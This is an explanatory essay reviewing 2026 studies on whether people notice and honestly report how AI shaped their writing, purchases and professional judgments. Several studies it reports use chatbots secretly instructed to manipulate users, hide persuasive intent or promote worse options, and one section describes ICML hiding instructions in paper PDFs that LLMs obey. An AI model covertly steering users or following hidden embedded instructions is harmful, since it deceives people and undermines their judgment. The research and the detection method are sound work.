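The effect of time is uncertain. University of Bayreuth's *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026) says that after seven days, the chance of recognizing an AI idea in one's own words "falls to 37.7%". But the researchers tested people only once, so there is no earlier figure to compare this with. A signer may do much better if she declares her AI use on the day she finishes, and worse if she answers a court's question six months later. People may also confuse the sources while they are still writing, in which case asking sooner would help less.

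In the same announcement, Zindulka says that asking people afterwards how they produced something "does not lead to realistic results", and recommends documenting the process from the outset. The evidence supports this claim for ideas in mixed workflows, but the claim is too strong for wording, where people were right 79 to 92% of the time. An error rate of one in five would still be serious in a sworn statement.

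Some of the answers counted as errors may have been reasonable. The software counted an idea as the AI's if the participant had pasted it in while the chatbot was available. But a participant could have thought of deposit schemes for plastic bottles, asked the chatbot about them, and pasted in its answer. She could also have turned a vague phrase like "Resilient Infrastructure" into a much more specific proposal of her own. A week later she saw only her finished sentence and was asked about the idea underlying it, so "my idea" would have been a defensible answer.

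A study of AI image editing shows that people can remember their part accurately and still disagree about credit. In *Who Shaped What?* (2026), participants marked which parts of a picture they saw as their own work, the AI's or joint work, and then looked at a record of how they had made it. The record reminded one participant of choices they had made about some buildings, and they decided that the buildings were more of a joint effort than they had thought. It reminded another of a specific request they had made about a road, but they still considered the road mainly the AI's because they had settled for a result they did not want.

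Finally, the participants in the chatbot experiment produced ideas and sentences, not decisions about other people. A radiologist who signs a report or a recruiter who rejects an applicant has to remember a judgment, which may leave no text of its own to remind her. Zindulka and colleagues expect people to remember even less when an AI makes decisions by itself, but they have not tested this.

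## Experiments on noticing how far AI moved one's judgment

Researchers have two main ways to measure how far an AI changed people's decisions. They can randomly assign people to receive different AI advice and compare the groups' decisions. Or they can ask each person for an answer, show her the AI's advice and ask again. The first method measures the advice's average influence but can't show which people it moved. The second shows how much each person's answer changed, but answering first may alter how she uses the advice.

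Researchers can then compare what people say with the measured influence, but they have rarely asked for a complete influence claim. More often they ask whether the AI seemed biased, how helpful it was, or why the person chose as she did. Someone can answer any of these questions honestly without mentioning that the AI changed her mind.

### Suggestions that finish a sentence

Autocomplete's influence may be especially hard to notice because its suggestions don't look like advice. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci et al., 2026), people wrote about contested issues while an AI assistant offered to complete their sentences in ways that favored one side. The issues included the death penalty, standardized tests in education and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.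 Across two experiments with 2,582 people, a survey afterwards showed that those who used the assistant had moved toward its position. Most were unaware of the bias and of its influence on them.

The researchers showed some participants the suggestions as ordinary text, to test whether the suggestions had only taught people new arguments. This moved attitudes less than autocomplete did, so part of the effect came from people working the AI's views into their own writing. Suppose someone with no firm opinion types "People who have served their sentence" and accepts the suggestion "should have a say in the laws they live under". Her essay now contains an argument for felon voting. Zindulka and colleagues found that people often claim an AI's idea as their own after putting it into a sentence, so she may later read her essay as a statement of what she already believed.

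Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the shift. So a lawyer who knows her research tool favors landlords may sincerely say she corrected for the bias, and still have corrected too little.

Warnings worked better in *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026). The study asked 150 people to plan a trip and research a work presentation with a chatbot that used manipulative tactics, such as flattery and pushing a brand. An animated dog warned some participants whenever the software detected one of these tactics. Participants who had the warnings followed 53.7% of the recommendations the chatbot was steering them toward, compared with 71.7% for those who did not. But they did not report being more aware of manipulation, and 80% of all participants never flagged a manipulative message.

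People can apparently get better at resisting an influence without getting better at describing it. They may also get better at noticing an influence without resisting it any better. Participants flagged the chatbot's pretense of human feelings 14% of the time, more often than any other tactic, but still went along with it in 73% of cases. Whether a signer noticed an influence may therefore be a poor indicator of how well she resisted it.

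### Sponsored books

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to keep from a real catalog. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Participants used either a search engine or a chatbot running on one of five AI models. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had promoted.

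| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

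The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

The chatbots in the second and third rows differed only in whether they tried to persuade. Persuasion raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34 percentage points, so it must have changed the choices of at least 34 in every 100 participants. Only 22 in 100 reported any steering. Even if the chatbot changed the choices of all 22, it also changed the choices of at least 12 in 100 who didn't notice. The true number is probably higher, because some who noticed would have picked the same book anyway.

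The same calculation gives a weaker result for the chatbot that hid its intent. That chatbot raised the share of people choosing sponsored books by about 14 points, and 14.6% of its users noticed steering, so the figures alone can't prove that it influenced anyone who didn't notice. Salvi and colleagues call its influence "nearly invisible", which fits the 85% of users who saw no steering. But hiding the intent also made the chatbot much less persuasive. Among the chatbots without labels, people noticed steering more often in those that influenced them more.

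The wording of a survey question can make people seem less aware of an influence than they are. Salvi and colleagues told the participants who saw labels that the chatbot would promote some books, and the labels showed which ones. These participants' average detection score was still only 35.1%. The researchers suspect that many of them did not think of labeled promotion as bias.

Participants could also swap their book for a dollar. Those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept their books about as often as everyone else. When the researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points. Most of those who had wanted their books evidently still did. A reader who says she chose a book because it looked good may be accurately reporting why she wanted it without explaining why it looked good to her.

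### Ratings of helpfulness

Amazon shows shoppers an AI-written summary of each product's customer reviews. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested how much these summaries matter. They asked 278 US adults to imagine buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a baby's changing table and garbage bags. Participants rated each product three times on a five-point scale: after reading its description, after reading either the AI summary or some customer reviews, and after reading the other. The researchers edited Amazon's summaries to create a positive and a negative version for each product.

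The researchers defined a source's influence as the rating after reading it minus the rating before. To get its directional influence, they multiplied this difference by 1 for a positive source and by −1 for a negative one, so that movement toward the source always counts as positive. If a negative summary lowers a camera's rating from 4 to 2, its influence is −2 and its directional influence is 2.

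On average, an AI summary moved people's attitude to a product 0.64 points in the summary's direction. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that a summary's influence was about 0.9 points if people read it before the reviews, but only 0.4 points if they read it after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Professionals usually see an AI draft first, and in this experiment the AI had the most effect when it came first.

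Participants consistently ranked the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even though the summaries sometimes moved them more. Wang and colleagues take this to suggest "unrecognized reliance", in which people may underestimate how much the AI influenced them. But ranking a source's helpfulness is different from reporting its influence. A shopper might lose interest in a camera after reading a negative summary, then learn from a review that its shutter sticks. She could know that the summary changed her mind and still rank the review as more helpful because it told her what was wrong.

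Between 46% and 60% of ratings stayed the same after people read the AI summary, depending on the measure and on whether the reviews agreed. So someone who said the summary made no difference would often have been right, at least to the nearest point on the scale.

Another experiment shows more clearly how little helpfulness ratings reveal. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes a study by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, in which 233 people asked AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option. They increased preference for it by up to 38 percentage points in the financial decisions, but at least about four in five people still called them helpful. A teacher who says an AI grading tool was helpful may be right, but her answer doesn't show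 how many grades it changed or whether the changes made grading fairer.

### Analysts who gave the agent's reasons

The experiments so far mostly involved members of the public making choices outside their work, whereas professionals have more knowledge to bring to a decision. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that professionals still make the decisions that matter when they hand work to an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind that post, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 analysts trained to work out causes from data.

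Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to study an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to expand or end it. They had to make four choices with no single right answer. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) gives the example of whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. For each choice, a coin flip decided, without the analysts' knowledge, which option the agent would favor. The agent then made the best honest case it could for that option.

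The analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with roughly half the time if the agent had had no influence. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when her agent favored it (86%) than when her agent favored the alternative (14%). If no analyst chose an option because the agent opposed it, the coin flip determined about 72 of every 100 decisions. In the other 28, the analysts followed their own view, which agreed with the agent half the time. So when an analyst agreed with her agent, there was about a five-in-six chance (72 out of 86) that she would have chosen differently if the coin had landed the other way.

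Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other side, according to *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026).

The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

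That last figure does not show that the other 85% would have denied the agent's influence. An analyst who has to justify measuring yield per hectare will naturally explain why it is a good measure, not who suggested it. Wright describes the analysts as "apparently completely unconsciously" presenting the agent's analysis as their own, but their answers don't establish that they did so unconsciously. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

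If the agent persuaded the analysts, they adopted its arguments as their own reasons and reported those reasons truthfully. They could not easily see that the opposite argument would probably have persuaded them too. An expert witness in this position could disclose every calculation the agent performed but omit its largest contribution, which was determining what to calculate.

The trial's analysts knew statistics but had no experience of farming, as Wright points out, so people who run cooperatives might have held firmer views. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Neither limitation seems likely to account for an effect of 72 points, but other professionals may defer less in their own field.

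### Physicians with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether medical training helps people notice that an AI has stopped working properly. In the study, 48 participants classified recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The paper describes the participants as physicians, but more than a third were final-year medical students and fewer than a quarter were experienced physicians.

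The researchers told participants that the AI was 96% accurate, but lowered its actual accuracy from 90% in the first set of ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally zero. Each set used the same ten recordings in a different order, so the sounds did not get harder. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording as an extra clue that something was wrong.

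The participants' accuracy with AI help fell from 81% to 58%. In the last set, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so every mistake matched the AI's answer. The participants therefore followed the AI in about 42% of cases.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes in the system, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed this. The difference is a reason to ask specific questions, though most participants still missed the decline. These answers are about the AI's reliability, so they are not influence claims. A physician could know exactly which answers she had changed because of the AI, but if she still thought it was 96% accurate, she would probably describe those changes as corrections.

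#### Measuring influence with a first answer

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their classification. Researchers call this requirement cognitive forcing. If a physician hears a murmur, answers "abnormal", and changes her answer after seeing that the AI's answer is "normal", her two answers record the change, so nobody has to ask her whether she felt influenced.

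This also helps rule out tiredness after 30 recordings as the reason accuracy fell. Participants' first answers, given without AI help, stayed about as accurate throughout. From the second set onward, their answers with AI help were less accurate than their first answers, which suggests that the AI caused the drop.

A person might still change her answer because she listened again, but an earlier experiment suggests that such second thoughts are rare. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their own. They changed it 32.7% of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3% of the time when it agreed. The AI's agreement may also have discouraged second thoughts, but a gap that large is hard to explain without the AI's influence.

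Using people's first answers as a baseline can miss AI influence that carries over from earlier cases. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants became less confident in their first answers as the AI got worse, even though those answers were no less accurate. Repeatedly disagreeing with the AI may have affected how they approached the next recording, before they saw the AI's suggestion.

#### Why answering first did not help

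Contrary to the researchers' expectations, participants who answered first did not resist bad advice better. In the last set, when the AI was always wrong, they got 52% right, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

One explanation is that participants' confidence in their own judgment fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the system's advertised accuracy of 96% contributed to this. Trusting that figure was reasonable. Suppose the AI really is 96% accurate, a physician is right 75% of the time, and they make mistakes independently. In 100 cases, the AI will be right and the physician wrong in 24, while the physician will be right and the AI wrong in only three. When they disagree, she should usually defer to the AI.

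The physician's frequent disagreements with the AI should have alerted her. She would disagree with a working AI in about 27% of cases. When the AI is always wrong, she disagrees with it whenever she is right, which is in 70% to 80% of cases. A record of her first answers would show the high rate of disagreement at once, but a physician concentrating on heart sounds has little reason to keep count.

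This was a small laboratory study, and it is unusual for an AI to decline quickly until it is wrong every time. Real faults may be harder to spot. Physicians who can examine the patient would also have more evidence against a wrong suggestion than the participants had. The study shows that having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion can measure its influence without reducing it, but not that cognitive forcing would fail in every clinic.

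AI can also change how doctors interpret treatment results. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports on two experiments led by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas. Doctors saw how well a treatment for a fictitious disease worked in patients whom an AI had labeled as highly sensitive or less sensitive to it. The treatment worked equally well in both groups, but the doctors judged it more effective in the "highly sensitive" patients. They made the same mistake again in the second experiment, where the treatment did nothing. Such a doctor could honestly say that she judged the treatment by its results, because the label had changed how the results looked to her.

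### Treatment plans that partly follow the AI

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* that physicians' decisions don't always fit the two categories that studies of AI advice often count, accepting the advice and rejecting it. Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection, can cause blood pressure to fall dangerously. Physicians have to decide how much fluid to give and whether to add vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

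In the experiment, 228 critical care physicians in the United States each decided four to six difficult cases based on real patients. Some physicians saw one treatment that the AI recommended, some saw a few options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Everyone also decided one randomly chosen case without AI. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible treatment in advance.

Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose one of the best treatments in 56.3% of decisions. If they had always followed the AI, they would have done so in only 31.8%. Physicians without AI did so in 47.1%, which is not reliably different from 56.3%. The researchers wanted to know how the physicians who saw a recommendation did so much better than the AI's advice.

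The researchers compared each decision with the AI's plan and called a plan "adjacent" if it was one step away, for example with the same fluids but one vasopressor instead of none. The table compares decisions by physicians who saw a single recommendation with decisions made without AI.

| Physician's choice | Without AI | With AI recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's exact plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
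| An adjacent plan, all cases | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
| An adjacent plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

A log that recorded only acceptance and rejection would show about 27 acceptances and 73 rejections per 100 decisions. Neither number would accurately measure the AI's influence. Physicians chose the AI's exact plan 8% of the time even without seeing it, so some acceptances would have happened anyway. The AI also influenced some of the plans logged as rejections. Suppose a physician intends to give neither fluid nor a vasopressor, and the AI recommends a liter of fluid and no vasopressor. If she gives the fluid and adds a vasopressor, the log records a rejection, although the AI changed half of her plan. Physicians in the study tended to accept the AI's advice on fluids while adjusting its advice on vasopressors.

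A count of adjacent plans would also miss the effect, because two opposite shifts left the overall figure almost unchanged. Fewer physicians chose adjacent plans when the advice was good, and more did when it was poor, apparently using the advice as a starting point and improving on it. The increase alone could be due to chance, but the difference between the two shifts was statistically reliable.

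A detailed log would not show whether the AI changed a physician's plan in a particular case unless it included the plan she had made before seeing the advice. Even without AI, a third of decisions were one step from the plan it would have recommended, so a physician whose plan is one step from the AI's may have moved toward it or may have started there.

### When people notice the influence

After each case, Sivaraman and colleagues also asked physicians to choose from a list of eight ways the AI might have influenced them, and the answers varied with the type of advice. Seven physicians wrote in separate comments that the AI had made them think harder about the patient or reassess the case, and five of them had seen a single recommendation. The list answers supported this pattern. One physician felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

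Seven comments is a small number, given that 158 physicians left comments, but they fit the results, since physicians with a single recommendation were also the best at improving poor advice. The seven comments describe an influence that comparing plans would miss, because a physician can spend longer on a case and still keep her original plan.

The best evidence that people can notice an AI's influence comes from *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). The researchers asked 240 people to rank three drug companies' stocks as investments, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. No order was clearly correct. The researchers assigned the AI a ranking to argue for, and for half the participants it adapted its arguments to their circumstances and values. For example, it might stress stability to someone close to retirement.

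Of the participants who heard these personalized arguments, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. On average, those who heard the arguments also moved further toward the AI's ranking and reported that the AI had influenced them more.

However, people who heard personalized arguments rated the AI no more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable than the other group did. A bank that asked its advisers only whether an AI gave good advice could therefore miss a change in the AI's influence that it might have found by asking about influence directly.

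The influence in this experiment was easy to notice because participants had settled on a ranking shortly before, and the AI openly argued for a particular order. Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate under similar conditions, when an influence is conspicuous and plausible. Autocomplete is very different because it puts the AI's position into the user's own sentence, often before she has decided what to say.

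The result also concerns groups, so it does not show that each person who changed her ranking reported more influence than each person who kept hers. Personalized arguments could have made everyone feel more influenced, including people whose rankings did not change. For example, an investor might report a strong influence because she felt that the AI understood her unusually well, yet leave her ranking as it was.

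People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved most toward it, yet they judged its advice to be less correct. They also had the furthest to move, so this doesn't necessarily mean that disagreement makes people easier to persuade. But it does show that people can disagree with an AI and still be influenced by it. A recruiter who says "I thought the software had scored her too low" may be describing that opinion accurately and still have rated the applicant lower than they would have without the score.

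## Declarations of AI use compared with independent evidence

Unlike most participants in these experiments, a reviewer who has promised not to use AI has something to lose by admitting that it shaped their work, as does an author who fears that editors will think less of an AI-assisted paper. Outside evidence can show that such a person's statement is wrong. To tell whether they were unable or unwilling to tell the truth, we also need to know what they must have been aware of at the time.

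### Reviewers who agreed not to use AI

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a large AI research conference, found an unusually reliable way to check declarations of AI use. Researchers review the papers that others submit to the conference. For 2026, the organizers set two policies on reviewers' use of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. Policy A banned it entirely. Policy B let reviewers use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to judge the paper or write the review.

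Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, explain that they offered two policies because researchers disagreed. Of the 74 past reviewers who answered a survey, about 40% strongly preferred to review under a ban on LLMs and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy (Policy B). The organizers also asked whether people who preferred Policy B would obey a ban. The answers suggested that breaches would be "non-negligible, but not rampant", though the organizers warned that respondents might have wanted to look good.

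Everyone under Policy A had either chosen it or said that either policy was fine, and all had explicitly agreed to its rules.

The organizers then hid an instruction in the PDF of every submission, telling any LLM to include two specific phrases in its review. They picked the two phrases at random for each paper from a list of 170,000 they had compiled. A person reading the paper would not see the instruction, but if a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted its answer into the review form, the review would usually contain both phrases.

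*On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, reports that this method caught 506 Policy A reviewers, who had used an LLM in 795 reviews. ICML deleted those reviews. It also removed 51 of the reviewers from its pool because more than half of their reviews showed LLM use.

ICML requires one author of each submission to be nominated as a reviewer, called a reciprocal reviewer. Of the 506 reviewers, 398 had this role, and ICML also rejected the 497 papers for which they had been nominated, about 2% of all submissions. The other 108 were not reciprocal reviewers for any active submission.

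#### Why the true number is higher

The phrases appear in a review only if the model follows the hidden instruction and the reviewer keeps the model's wording. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time. If the rate were exactly 80%, the 795 detected reviews would imply about 990 in which a reviewer had pasted in a chatbot's text. That figure leaves out reviewers who rewrote the text and those who described the paper to a chatbot without uploading it. The method was also publicly known for almost the entire review period, so a careful offender could have found and removed the instruction.

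The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews, but that total includes reviews under Policy B, for which ICML took no such action. The share must therefore have been higher among reviews by people who had agreed to use no AI. If half of all reviews had been under Policy A, for example, the share would have been about 2%.

#### Why false accusations were rare

A reviewer who read the paper without AI would have had no reason to use the two phrases from the hidden instruction. The organizers estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review across the entire conference. Someone also read every flagged review to check whether the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was only reporting it.

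Ordinary AI detectors are less reliable because they judge a text by its style. ICLR, another large AI conference, requires authors and reviewers to disclose their use of LLMs. In 2026 it used detectors only to choose which papers to examine more closely, and it acted only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence such as invented references. This approach catches careless authors, but an author who used AI heavily, checked every reference and didn't disclose it would probably go undetected.

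#### Why this was not a memory problem

A reviewer generally had to give the paper to an LLM and copy its answer to get caught. People know when they are doing this, and they don't need to remember a week later which ideas were their own. Some reviewers later wrote to the organizers to acknowledge the violation and accept responsibility.

Some reviewers may have made honest mistakes. One who had accepted either policy could have forgotten which applied, and another might have asked a student to draft the review without knowing that the student used a chatbot. But these mistakes, which are about the rules or someone else's work, are unlikely to explain most of the 795 reviews. ICML says it is not judging anyone's intentions.

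The case is weaker evidence of lying, because the reviewers agreed to the rule before they did the work. A reviewer could have agreed sincerely and broken the rule later. The hidden phrases show that 506 reviewers broke it, but not how many would have denied doing so if asked.

### Authors who did not mention AI

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, examined the policies of 5,114 leading journals. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI, and nearly all of those required disclosure. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023. Only 76 of them, about 0.1%, disclosed AI help with the writing.

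The researchers estimated how much AI text the papers contained using a statistical method that finds the mixture of human and AI writing that best explains the wording of a large group of papers. By early 2025, the disclosure rate had risen to 0.43%, but the estimated proportion of AI content was roughly 17%, about 40 times as high.

He and Bu describe this as one disclosure for every 40 papers that show signs of AI use, but they compared the share of text produced by AI with the share of papers that disclosed using it. If AI produced 17% of the text, it could have written 17% of the papers in full or 17% of every paper. More than 17% of the papers could therefore contain some AI text, which would make the gap wider.

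The method can also overestimate AI use, because it can mistake formulaic technical prose or the writing of non-native English speakers for AI text. Three other detection methods showed similar trends, but they might share some of these weaknesses. Still, detection errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between detected and declared use. If half of the apparent AI text were written by humans, the ratio would still be 20 to 1, and the estimate would have to be 40 times too high to close the gap.

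Other problems concern what counts as a missing disclosure:

- He and Bu counted disclosures in the methods and acknowledgments sections, but many journals ask for them just before the references, and a few collect them in a cover letter or through the submission system.
- They did not know when each journal had introduced its policy, so some authors may have submitted their papers before anyone asked them about AI.
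- Their method can't distinguish a paper that AI wrote from one in which it polished the English, which some authors may not have thought they had to report.

Poor memory probably explains few of the missing statements, because an author who used a chatbot last month will usually remember it. He and Bu suggest that some authors do not know or understand the rules, and that others fear editors and reviewers will doubt their originality. He and Bu can't tell from their data how common each reason is. The method estimates AI use for groups of papers, so it doesn't identify individual authors to ask.

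Disclosure rules are often vague. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that 35 of 65 computer science conferences had disclosure policies, mostly based on those of four professional societies. Two of these societies say that authors should disclose any use of AI but give little guidance on when or where. None of the four specifies what details to include. An author who had a chatbot suggest the hypothesis, write the code and draft the discussion could apparently comply by writing "We used ChatGPT", a true statement from which a reader would learn very little about who did what.

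### Programmers who misjudged their speed

A trial by METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, is a much clearer case of people being unable to report accurately. In early 2025, 16 experienced programmers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI, then compared how long the tasks took.

Dubach (2026) notes that tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, but the programmers believed that it had made them 20% faster. A task that would take an hour without AI therefore took about 71 minutes with it on average, while the programmers' belief implies about 48 minutes.

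The programmers had little reason to mislead METR, and they knew when they had used AI. But each did a given task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. People who say how much AI influenced a decision face the same difficulty, because they never saw what they would have decided without it. The comparison is limited, though, since a person can misjudge her speed and still know exactly which code she wrote or which suggestion changed her mind.

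METR (2026) has since repeated the experiment with newer AI tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. The results changed considerably:

| Experiment | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, original programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

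METR considers the later figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit of AI. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One wrote that they avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 hours alone. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long they had spent on any one task. METR concludes in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that recent models materially speed programmers up.

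The 2025 slowdown therefore no longer describes AI tools, but it still shows how badly people can misjudge a tool's effect. A programmer who wrongly believed in early 2025 that AI made her 20% faster might have been about right a year later because the tools had improved, even if she was no better at judging their effect. METR still warns that programmers' own estimates of large speedups can be quite unreliable.

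People may have some idea of where AI helps them, though. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the later data and estimated a speedup of 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% across all tasks. If this difference is real, programmers may be better at judging which tasks AI speeds up than at estimating how many hours it saves.

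### People who knew and did not say

*The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) studied people who had just used AI and could hardly have forgotten it. In the first experiment, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, edited an AI draft of another, chose a third from three AI versions, and received a fourth, AI-written postcard that they could not change. They then uploaded each postcard to a website and filled in a blank author field.

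Participants mostly said that the three postcards the AI had helped to produce should belong to the AI. Yet for each of those postcards, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI in the author field. Even when the AI had written every word, 23 left it out. Most gave only their own name.

The participants' explanations suggest that many did not think they were hiding anything. Seventeen of the 30 said that people should not have to mark texts that AI had helped to write. One called it "just a tool to say what the writer wants to say", and another thought it was enough to review the text before sending it. Participants may also have thought the question was about who sent the postcard, since the name on a postcard normally identifies the sender. People who buy a card with a printed verse sign it without claiming to have written the verse.

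The second experiment, with 96 people, supports this explanation. Everyone received a finished postcard, and the blank field became a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3" (the model's name) and the participant's own name. In this experiment, 71 people (74%) credited the AI, compared with seven of the 30 (23%) who had received a finished postcard in the first. Many people were apparently willing to name the AI once the form listed it. The menu may not explain the whole difference, because the experiments used different people and ChatGPT's release between them had made AI writing much more familiar.

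Twenty-five people still left the AI out. Each participant also received a postcard supposedly written by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, and only 17 left Sasha out. Some said that omitting Sasha would hurt a person's feelings or deny someone credit for their work, while an AI was more like a word processor.

Participants declared the author immediately after seeing where the text came from, so inability can't explain these omissions. Unwillingness explains some of them, but probably far fewer than the first experiment suggests. No rule required participants to disclose, and their jobs weren't at stake. A lawyer questioned directly by a judge has a clearer duty to answer and more to lose by answering truthfully.

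### What disclosure costs

One of the postcard writers opposed compulsory disclosure, saying that people would be offended to learn that the writer "couldn't be bothered" to write the text. That fear seems justified. An article in The Conversation describes two experiments in which Jiaqi Zhu and a colleague showed AI-generated messages, such as an emailed apology, to more than 1,300 people in the United States. Some were told that a person had written the message, some that an AI had, and some that it could be either. The rest were told nothing about the author.

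Readers who knew that a message came from an AI thought much less of the sender, whom they called lazy or insincere. Those who believed that a person had written the same words found the sender genuine and thoughtful, and readers who had no information about the author were just as favorable. Even frequent AI users did not become suspicious, and they judged senders who disclosed using AI only slightly less harshly than other readers did.

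Senders are therefore worse off if they disclose AI use than if they say nothing. Suppose a manager has a chatbot write a condolence note to an employee. The employee may feel insulted if the manager says so, but will probably assume that the manager wrote it if she says nothing. The experiments show that people have a motive to conceal AI use, but not how often they act on it, because the participants judged other people's messages and did not have to disclose anything themselves.

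The penalty may also be smaller for other kinds of work. An apology is supposed to show effort, but a patient may not mind whether the radiologist typed every word of a report as long as it is right. Any penalty, though, falls on the people who disclose, so a journal that treats disclosed AI use as a reason to doubt a paper discourages later authors from disclosing it.

### When people have reason to credit the AI

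Sometimes people benefit from exaggerating the AI's role. An official who made a bad decision may prefer to say the software made it, and a company that sells AI has a commercial reason to credit its product with a discovery.

A dispute in 2026 shows how hard it can be to check such a claim. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that the company's AI model, Claude, had found a new enzyme system "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system comes from viruses that infect bacteria and includes DNA repeats that resemble part of CRISPR, the basis of a gene-editing tool. Nobody yet knows what the system does. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them.

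Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) compares several descriptions Anthropic has given of its scientists' role. The announcement limits their involvement to "the initial prompt and the lab work". Dario Amodei, the chief executive, credited the discovery "mostly, though not entirely" to Claude. According to the technical report, the search ran without human intervention, but in a second phase "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code".

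These accounts are compatible if "discovery" means only the search. If it also includes the later analysis, the scientists did more than write a prompt and run laboratory tests. As in the earlier experiments with mixed workflows, the answer depends partly on which work a person has in mind.

Outside scientists disagree about how much direction the agents needed. Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin as saying that such systems are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field." Finkelstein also points out that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London sees a real change, because an agent took a broad direction and used its own judgment about what mattered in the data.

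Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says that his team had already made essentially the same finding and had shared unpublished work with Claude. He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his team's work. He thinks it more likely that the search drew on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Anthropic says that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists have no access to them.

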